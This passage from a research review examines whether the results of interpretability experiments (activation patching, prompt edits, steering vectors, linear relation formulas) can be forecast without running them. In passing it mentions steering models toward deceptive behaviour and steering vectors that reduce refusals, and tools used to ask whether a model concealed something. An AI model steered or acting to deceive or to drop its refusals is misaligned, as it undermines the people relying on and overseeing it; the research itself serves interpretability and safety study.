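| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned copy | Yes | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
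| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned copy | No | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned copy | Yes | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned copy | No | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Yes | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

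Training matters, but the untrained models are a poor baseline. Guessing by coin toss would give an F1 of about 50, so a score of 24.4 means the untrained model failed at the task in some more basic way.

The copy of Qwen3-8B predicts the right final answer in 71.0% of cases (content match), but it also correctly predicts whether that answer is a change in only 64.0% (exact match). In the other 7%, it has the final answer right but is wrong about whether it changed, so it must be wrong about the target's answer without any patch, even though it started out as the same model.

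### How much the location gives away

In Li and colleagues' training data for the Llama target, a patch's location helps forecast its result, although their balanced sampling should prevent this. Changed and unchanged cases are evenly split overall, but not at each location. At the last token of the subject in the first eight layers, 1,101 of 1,203 patches changed the answer, compared with 55 of 847 at the words of the relation ("is the capital of") in the last eight layers.

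A predictor could exploit this by forecasting "changed" whenever most training patches of the same kind changed the answer. The published counts are detailed enough to score this simple rule, though Li and colleagues don't do so. All 489 test patches at what they call the "changed answer option" changed the answer, so that label probably depends on the result or on the hidden source prompt. Treating these patches as ordinary patches on a wrong option, so that the rule uses only information in the question, gives a macro F1 of about 74 on the 5,600 test patches.

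The copy without the vector scored 73.9, Qwen3-8B with the vector 75.1, and the copy with the vector 77.5. The trained predictors therefore predict whether the answer changes barely better than a table with 16 entries does. The table does contain knowledge about the target, since every entry comes from experiments on it, but storing that knowledge doesn't require a language model with 8 billion weights.

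The location can also reveal the new answer. If the Rome run's activation at the word "Italy" in the list replaces the one from the Paris run, "Italy" is a natural guess. Suppose the rule predicts the patched option in such cases, repeats the original answer when it predicts no change, and otherwise picks one of the five other options at random. If the rule is always given the original answer, and if "changed answer option" means the option that the target switched to, its prediction is exactly right about 45% of the time. That is about the same as the copy without the vector (45.2%) and slightly below the copy with it (48.6%).

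Li and colleagues publish no such counts for the Qwen target, where the copy did much better on exact match. The rule might do better there too. Future studies should report a location-only baseline next to every trained predictor, since it takes almost no computation.

### What the vector adds, and what nobody has tried

Without the vector, the copy of Qwen3-8B scores 4.1 points lower on exact match, 3.7 lower on F1 and 2.4 lower on content match. For the Llama target, the drops are 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 points. The comparison does not support the conclusion that a predictor hardly needs the target's activations, for two reasons.

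The predictor in both conditions is a fine-tuned copy, so withholding v removes only one activation, and the predictor can probably approximate many others by itself. The experiment also can't separate the value of the vector from the value of knowing what went into the patch. The question never mentions the Rome sentence, so v is the predictor's only clue to the source. A researcher with no access to activations would still know that the patch came from the Rome sentence and could tell the predictor.

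This suggests a larger experiment. Every predictor would train on the same patches and answer the same test questions, and only its identity and its information about the source would vary. For the Qwen target, the exact-match scores so far fill three of the eight cells:

| Information about the source | Fine-tuned copy | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | Not tried |
| The sentence, in words | Not tried | Not tried |
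| The vector | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Both | Not tried | Not tried |

The most important combination is a predictor that is a different model from the target and is given the sentence in words. It would have neither the target's activations nor its weights, so a good score would mean that past results and a written description are enough to make the prediction. Comparing its score with that of the same model given both the sentence and the vector would show what activations add. There is a fair chance that they add nothing, since a predictor can infer the expected answer more directly from the word "Rome" than from several thousand numbers.

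The experiment should also include the location-only rule and test on relations absent from training. It should cover more than one model family, because the existing results differ between targets. For Qwen, the copy without the vector beats the outsider with the vector on all three measures. For Llama, the copy without the vector scores higher on exact match (45.2 to 41.7) but lower on F1 (73.9 to 75.1).

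Withholding the other parts of the question made little difference. Without the layer numbers, exact match was slightly higher for both targets (65.0 and 49.7), and without the token it was 63.9 and 47.3. The predictor can evidently infer the layers and token from the vector. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to name them from only the prompt and the vector, it was right 98.7% of the time.

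### Removing a hint

Li and colleagues also predict the results of an experiment that changes the input and uses no vectors. The target answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a hint such as "The answer is B" added to the question. The predictor forecasts how the answer would change without the hint.

| Target | Predictor | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
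|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

The copy of Qwen3-8B is 25 points ahead of the outsider on exact match, by far the largest advantage in the study. This may simply be because the copy can predict what the target says without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. Its answer will usually match the target's, including the target's mistakes. An outsider can also answer the question, but it makes different mistakes. The copy's method is close to running the experiment on a nearly identical model, since the experiment is short enough to fit in a single forward pass.

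### Prompt edits in the wild

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a much more varied set of input changes. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in a target's responses to real user prompts. It edits the prompt to find the cause and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit. CHIVE changes only the prompt, whereas interpretability experiments such as ablation and patching change the network's internals. The study is still relevant because it directly measures how much a predictor gains from reading the target's activations.

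In one case, the target was Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. A user asked it to explain a script containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A predictor would receive the original conversation, the behaviour, its original rate and the proposed renaming. It would then estimate the probability that the renaming changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points.

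Karvonen and colleagues counted such a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims that fell in between. They also removed vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't reproduce. These filters make the labels reliable, but they also make the test somewhat easier than predicting the result of every edit someone might try. The false claims are still hypotheses that the investigating model chose to test.

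The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each predictor worked once from the conversation alone and then with one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
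- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two substantially lowered Gemini's score. For Opus 4.8, varying the number of tool calls or of tokens it could inspect changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, without the filters, and on a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

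The first column shows that Opus 4.8 ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time, though it had never trained on Gemma's results and saw none of its activations. These predictions still required running Gemma, because Opus 4.8 was given an actual response from it, and a response often contains good clues about what caused it.

### Why reading the activations didn't help

The tools did change the predictors' forecasts. In one case, a user asked which small model to build a chatbot on, and Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language, and it initially put the probability at 0.50. The natural-language autoencoder showed no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, so Opus lowered its forecast to 0.25,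 which was the right direction.

In another case, Gemma filled in the name of the streamer "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of the name itself and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Given only the conversation, Opus had reached the right answer, but narrowly, at 0.56.

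The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the conversation, but hardly ever the connection between them. They explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the forecast from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

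Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools would find the connection or whether activations don't contain it. They let the predictors read activations but not change them, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment. Some edits may be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows how far 0.81 is from the best possible score.

In their blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such tools in its safety reports for questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. Those behaviours are more sophisticated than a coding mistake, so the model may represent them more clearly, and the null result doesn't rule out that the tools help there. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive, and they call the result discouraging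 for behaviours that are harder to check.

The small gain from the vector in Li and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. In a patching experiment, the vector is part of the description of the intervention. In CHIVE, the text fully describes the edit, and the activations only show the target's state before it. A predictor may well need vectors to forecast the effect of inserting a vector but not the effect of renaming a parameter.

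Limited evidence also suggests that a model can predict from text alone what an activation-reading tool will find. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The models' training data ended before the paper with the four cases appeared, though it may have included descriptions of similar behaviours.

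### Training on prompt edits

Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured edits as training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about itself and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. On claims from new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, including on conversations from a different source. On the unfiltered claims, they beat it by 0.015 and 0.033. Their advantage was mostly in cases with a vague mechanism, where the smaller model scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. This makes sense because a vague regularity in one model's behaviour is hard to guess from a single conversation but can show up in thousands of past results.

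The trained models also got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change a model's answer, although no training example came from that task. The task had two versions, each with 150 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 150 in which it hadn't. The hint was the user's own verdict on a moral dispute in one version, and a cue such as a professor's opinion on an MMLU question in the other. The table shows how often each predictor forecast a change when there was one and when there wasn't.

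| Target | Predictor | Moral disputes: real change | Moral disputes: no change | MMLU: real change | MMLU: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
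| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Accuracy can be calculated directly because the two kinds of case are equally common. The trained Qwen3-8B was right on 86.5% of the moral disputes and 65% of the MMLU questions, compared with 77.5% and 82.5% for Opus. The large model rarely predicted a change. Its AUROC was better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so it had learned to rank the cases, but its threshold for predicting a change was far too high. Adjusting the threshold on a few measured cases would probably fix much of this.

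Earlier work had got about as far as generalising from one format of hint to another. Generalising to hints after training on thousands of varied edits is a much stronger result. But nobody has shown anything similar for internal interventions. Li and colleagues trained and tested their predictor on the same kind of patch, and it would be interesting to know if it could forecast the result of an ablation.

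### Does a model predict itself best?

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence of privileged access, because a copy of each target predicted it better than a different model trained on the same data. If they are right, anyone building a predictor should start from a copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same comparison on prompt edits. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about itself and the same number about the other model. Neither model had an advantage on claims about itself.

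Earlier work is just as divided. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could. Karvonen and colleagues note that the advantage didn't appear when Binder's group tested hints, using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a negative result from 2025 by Song and colleagues, who compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

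Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a predictor's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is the same model. Predictors had to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model compared the descriptions with reference labels. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same design, scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when it started with a mapping between its own activations and the target's. Much of the disadvantage of using a different model may therefore come from giving it vectors in an unfamiliar format. The same could be true in patching experiments, and testing a different model without giving it a vector would show how much.

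Prompt edits are written in words, which every model can read, so this explanation fits the lack of an advantage in CHIVE. It does not explain the large advantage on Li and colleagues' hints, which involved no vectors. But a copy can find a one-letter answer by answering the question itself, whereas no model can work through dozens of long responses before saying yes or no. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that Binder's positive result would be expected if the model was simulating its own forward pass. None of this explains why Binder's group found no advantage with hints. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the effect is fragile, or that it takes more training data to appear on a more varied task.

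Singh and colleagues cite a proposal by Song's group that a model should count as introspecting only if it is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider. Singh and colleagues found such methods for two earlier studies, in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the word vectors entering the first layer predicted the same labels about equally well, or better. In one comparison on Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. When Singh and colleagues redefined the labels so that the text gave no clue to them, the models' performance fell to near that of always guessing the most common label.

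Unlike an outsider, a copy might end up forecasting itself instead of the frozen target, because fine-tuning changes the copy's own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which shares three authors with Li and colleagues' paper, found this happening in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with hints. When at least about 70% of the training labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, its explanations matched that behaviour better than they matched the original model's. Below that level, they matched neither. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent such drift by penalising changes in how Qwen3-8B responds to ordinary prompts. The penalty kept its behaviour almost constant but didn't improve its forecasts.

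For now, a copy or close relative of the target seems to be the best predictor when the question contains one of the target's vectors or depends on the target's exact answer. For prompt edits, a strong model that reads the conversation does about as well without any training on past results.

### The price in real experiments

For the Llama target, Li and colleagues used 13,454 patches for training and 5,600 for testing. They ran more than that, because they tried every block and token position and then discarded some results to balance the data. Each patch is a forward pass on a short prompt, so an academic group could run them all. This leaves open whether the predictor saves any computation once it is trained.

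Let c be the cost of one experiment, f the cost of one forecast, n the number of training experiments, F the cost of fine-tuning and m the number of results wanted afterwards. The predictor saves money only if

n × c + F + m × f < m × c

With Li and colleagues' copy, f is at least about as large as c, because the predictor has as many weights as the target, reads the whole Paris prompt plus the question, and also needs the vector from the Rome run. The inequality can therefore never hold, no matter how many forecasts someone wants. Their experiment shows that such forecasts are possible, but they would save compute only with a much smaller predictor or one that forecasts many patches at once.

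Forecasting saves more computation on prompt edits, because measuring the effect of one edit takes 10 to 30 responses of up to 500 tokens each, while a forecast takes a single word. But the training data is expensive. CHIVE ran 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B, which cost about $26,000 for the investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, excluding the cost of running Qwen3-8B. At five to eight edits per investigation and ten responses per edit, the investigations required 1.4 to 2.3 million responses. The resulting 8-billion-weight model forecasts about as well as Opus 4.8 without this training, so the saving is the difference in price between querying the two models. Karvonen and colleagues say that a cheaper investigator can reduce the cost of the investigations by more than 90%.

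A copy of the model being studied may need fewer results to train on than a different model does. In the experiment on describing directions, Li and colleagues also trained on only 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B, the different model, reached 35% of its own. The paper doesn't report how the patching score changes with the amount of training data, so it is unknown whether a few hundred patches would have been enough.

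## Forecasting steering and probing from other models and cheaper measurements

Training a predictor on the target model's past results takes thousands of experiments. For steering, one measurement that takes little compute may be enough, and it may not have to come from the target model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a measurement that forecasts which concepts a steering vector can push a model towards. Researchers now mostly find this out by trying the vectors.

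### Reading the answer early

Billa uses the logit lens, which reads an intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer, and counts how often the top token is already the right answer:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top token of U · norm(h(ℓ)) is the right answer

Here U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. For "Paris is the capital of", the vector at "of" after layer 20 counts as a success if "France" scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Computing A for every layer requires no training and only one ordinary run per prompt.

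The steering experiments use concepts with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". The steering vector d is the usual difference between two averages, one for each answer. Billa adds d to prompts whose answer is the second one and measures how much the probability of the first answer rises.

A should track this result because the readout is roughly additive:

U · norm(h + d) ≈ U · norm(h) + U · norm(d)

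The effect on "Europe" then depends on the score that d gives to "Europe". If applying the output matrix to individual activations already gives the right answers, the difference between the two averages should give the target word a high score. This argument is rough because layer normalisation isn't linear and the later layers also respond to d. It should hold best near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

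Billa tested 24 concepts on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The rank correlation between a concept's highest A at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91.

Under this explanation, the score that d gives to the target word determines the effect, so that score should predict the effect better than A does. But its correlation with the effect was only 0.73 to 0.84. Billa suggests that A captures more of how the model organises the concept. A may also simply reflect whether the model knows the answer. On five larger sets of prompts, A at the best layer was between 0.47 and 0.95 for prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, and at most 0.17 for the others. Plain accuracy might therefore forecast steering about as well, without measuring activations. Billa doesn't make this comparison.

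### Better at ruling concepts out

A correlation of 0.86 sounds like a precise forecast, but many of the concepts have almost no signal and almost no effect, which makes them easy to rank. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Answers | Highest A | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| Living thing | plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
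| Continent | Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Parity | even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Phase | solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Temperature | hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| Weight | heavy / light | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Age | ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the full set, 12 concepts had a highest A below 0.1, and steering raised the answer's probability by at most 2.4 percentage points for each. For the 12 concepts above 0.1, steering raised it by at least 13 points in five cases and by 0.6 to 6.4 points in the other seven. A low value therefore reliably predicted that steering would fail, but slightly fewer than half of the concepts with a high value showed a large effect. Among the 12 concepts above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52. It was 0.50 for Pythia-2.8B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 for the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

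Parity shows how a forecast can fail. The model often ranks the right answer first, but the steering vector doesn't point toward that answer, and more than 13,000 tokens get a higher score from the vector than "odd" does. Billa's text also lists gender as a failure, with a rise of only 0.012, but the table gives 0.151. Only the table's value reproduces the published correlation of 0.52, so the text is probably wrong.

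The 24 concepts also have unusually uniform prompts. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. Every answer in the main experiments is a single token, so the results provide little evidence about steering a model's tone or honesty. One unaffiliated researcher did the study, and an independent replication would be valuable.

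### Measuring one model to forecast another

The paper's most important result for forecasting is that A measured on one model can predict steering effects on another. When A was measured on Gemma-2-2B, it predicted steering effects with a correlation of 0.85 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 when it was measured on those models themselves. When A was measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an even smaller model, the correlations were 0.88 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B.

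These forecasts use nothing the target computed, so they meet the "no run at all" standard. Using the target's own activations raised the correlation by 0.05 and 0.03, well within the noise, since with 23 concepts a 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.67 to 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found no benefit from reading the target's activations, though they were forecasting the effects of prompt edits. Billa's paper elsewhere gives a range of 0.64 to 0.88 for forecasts between models, so some pairs must have done considerably worse.

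The forecasts predict the order of the concepts but not the size of the effects. Steering towards a continent raised the probability by 0.198 in Gemma and by 0.77 in Llama. A researcher who needs the size of an effect would still have to run a few experiments on the target model to set the scale.

The forecast may also reflect the prompts rather than the concepts. Every model received the same templates, so if a template doesn't lead models to say "heavy" or "light", A will be near zero in all of them, and a steering vector made from those prompts may fail in all of them too. Measuring A with one set of templates and steering the target with another would separate the two explanations. The comparison also needs a second baseline that uses Gemma's steering results as the forecast for Llama. If that works much better, A is only worth using when steering the small model takes too much time or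 compute.

### Choosing a layer

A can also help choose the layer at which to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, A was zero up to layer 15 on all five larger sets of prompts and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Excluding the last layer, where the logit lens behaves oddly, steering at the layer with the highest A gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on every set.

A much simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer, does nearly as well. It gives 100%, 99.6%, 100%, 92% and 79% of the best effect on the five sets. So most of the success comes from knowing that steering towards a one-word answer works late in the network. Across the five sets, the correlation between A and the steering effect was 0.78. It fell to 0.51 when Billa controlled for depth, though that figure uses a slightly different kind of correlation.

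A forecaster could probably predict this late rise from general knowledge, because Billa found it in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and also in the non-transformers Mamba and RWKV. It may not extend to steering broader behaviours. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, refusals and compliant answers were already almost perfectly separable at the middle layer.

Billa also tried using a trained probe to choose which layer to steer. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but on sequences such as days and months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa concludes that a probe can find information that can't be used for steering. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The target answer for sequences was "November", which was right for only 10 of 433 prompts.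 If the probe's task was to pick out those prompts, as the description suggests, always answering "no" would have been right 97.7% of the time.

### Do the examples point the same way?

Steering vectors for behaviours come from many pairs of examples, and the pairs may disagree. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, tests whether this disagreement predicts failure. The target is Llama 2-7B-Chat, and the data are 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each pair consists of the same question with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a difference Δᵢ, and the steering vector s is the average difference. Then

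agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, s)

Adding one vector can work for every question if all the differences point in roughly the same direction, but if they scatter, they partly cancel out and their average represents few of them well. Braun found that in sets where the differences agreed more in direction, steering had larger effects and moved the model away from the intended behaviour on fewer questions. The share of such questions ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

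A second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projects the activations onto that direction and divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread around them. Better separation also correlated with better steering. Both measures use activations that the researcher already needs to make the vector, so these forecasts take almost no extra computation, but they still require running the target model.

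Braun also made vectors from seven styles of training prompt. Some pairs of vectors for the same behaviour were almost perpendicular, with a cosine as low as 0.07. Even so, the behaviours that were easy to steer with one style were mostly easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. Whether steering works seems to depend much more on the behaviour than on the vector. A researcher could therefore use results from one prompt style to forecast how well another will steer, without seeing the new vector.

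Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the success of steering, across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to contradict the result on separation, but they used the raw size of the gap. Braun's measure divides the gap by the spread, which matters because a large gap doesn't help much if the individual examples vary even more.

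The two studies also measured success differently. Braun measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers. In Bas and Novak's study, GPT-4.1 scored how strongly a steered response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. A model that is already agreeable will score high on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. Subtracting the unsteered model's score would have made the two studies' results easier to compare.

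### Forecasting from a description of the behaviour

Braun describes predicting steerability from a description alone as "a long-term aspiration". Bas and Novak's results suggest one rule that such a predictor might use. They compared steering with simply telling the model to adopt the trait:

| Kind of behaviour | Score with steering | Score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
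| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. If they are right, a predictor could make a useful forecast from the name of the behaviour. But the explanation came after the results, and their other experiment doesn't fully support it. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did badly in both comparisons, so the claim about imitating particular people seems more reliable. A proper test would have the predictor commit to a ranking of new behaviours before anyone steers the model.

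### Crowded and isolated features

Researchers can also steer with the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned, so they don't need to collect examples for each behaviour. They still have to find a suitable strength for each feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to forecast that strength from how close the feature's direction is to those of other features. They define the required strength as the smallest value on a fixed grid that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

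They argue that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours. If two directions have cosine similarity c, adding α times the first changes the component along the second by about α × c. A feature with many close neighbours that also promote refusal should therefore need less steering strength. Consistent with this, the neighbours of the easiest features to steer were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of the hardest.

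The main predictor is the average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest directions. Its rank correlation with the required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but disappeared at layer 24. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were about −0.2. On Qwen3-8B, closeness to other features didn't help rank the features that steering could move by required strength. The features that never reached the threshold tended to be close to others, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

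In one setting, the geometry was better than a small experiment at predicting how strongly a feature would need to be steered. Steering each feature once at strength 1 and measuring the change in refusals gave a correlation of −0.339 with the strength eventually needed, compared with −0.435 for the neighbours. Steering at strength 1 may be too weak to change refusals measurably.

The method ranks features but hardly predicts the strength each one needs, partly because those strengths vary so little. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 features reached the threshold. Of these, 23 needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3 and 25 needed 5. Always guessing 3 would be exactly right for 44% of them and within one grid step for all but one. A finer grid of strengths would test the method better.

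Khan, Channawar and colleagues say their predictors can be computed before any forward pass. This is true of the cosine similarities once the autoencoder exists, but training the autoencoder required the target's activations. The researchers also ran the target to choose features, selecting those that were more active on safety-related prompts and generally keeping only those that changed the output in a preliminary steering test. The forecasts therefore meet only the "not this run" standard, and nobody knows how well they would work on features chosen without running the target.

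### From chat to agents

A steering forecast may also fail when the same model works in a different setting. Researchers usually choose the strength of a vector on single chat questions, but developers increasingly deploy models as agents that call tools and work through many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how strength affects refusals in both settings and compared the strengths needed for half the maximum effect. Strengths are not comparable between models, so only the percentages are:

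| Model | Aim | Strength in chat | Strength as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusals | 17.76 | 17.53 | −1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.88 | 12.38 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusals | 33.01 | 20.64 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | More refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fewer refusals | 17.05 | 6.19 | −64% |

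The 1% change is indistinguishable from zero. Llama is the only model that needed more strength, and its increase is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule for which strengths to include.

Measurements that take little compute didn't forecast these shifts. Activation norms were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting in all five cases Pinto checked, so the same steering vector was relatively larger there. If this explained the shifts, every model would need less steering strength as an agent, but Llama did not.

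Pinto also had a formula that ranked the earlier models perfectly, first four of them and then five. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the formula's prediction that Gemma would need more strength as an agent, but it needed much less. Forecasts should come before results because a researcher who can try several formulas can easily find one that ranks four or five models perfectly by chance.

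Billa's A predicted the shift less accurately than a baseline that used no measurement. Pinto fitted A on three of four model families and predicted the shift for the fourth. The average error was 68.8, compared with 9.4 for predicting the average shift of the other three. Billa never claimed that A could forecast such a shift, and four families are too few to settle whether it can. Another of Billa's measures, how strongly small random changes to the activations affect the output, had an error of only 3.0. But with so few families, Pinto couldn't clearly distinguish its performance from that of the formula that failed on Gemma.

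A researcher could therefore use one model to guess which concepts will be steerable in another, but would still have to measure the right steering strength for the second model in the setting where it will be used.

### Counting facts in the training data

How often a fact appears in a model's training data may affect whether the model represents it in a simple way. If so, a predictor could forecast some results by counting words in that data, without running the target or any other model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive.

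They asked how well a single linear formula can stand in for the model's own computation of a relation. Let s be the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model produces the answer ("Paris"). The formula is

o ≈ W s + b

Merullo and colleagues calculate W by measuring how small changes in s change o in each of eight examples and averaging the results. They then use the formula to calculate an edit to the subject's activation that should make the model give another subject's answer. The score, which they call causality, is the share of edits that succeed. This test is more demanding than probing, which only requires reading a property from the activations.

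The targets were OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, three models with public training data. For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. They repeated the measurements at eight points during training.

These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone. Average causality was above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of the stage of training, and relations that were already above the threshold after 41 billion tokens usually had a good linear formula by then. The correlation is therefore less likely to reflect only the model's general improvement during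 training.

OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when it had a few examples in the prompt, so a forecaster relying on accuracy would have expected a good linear formula. But causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, and this low count correctly predicts the poor formula. A low count is still weaker evidence than a high one, because some relations below the thresholds also have good linear formulas.

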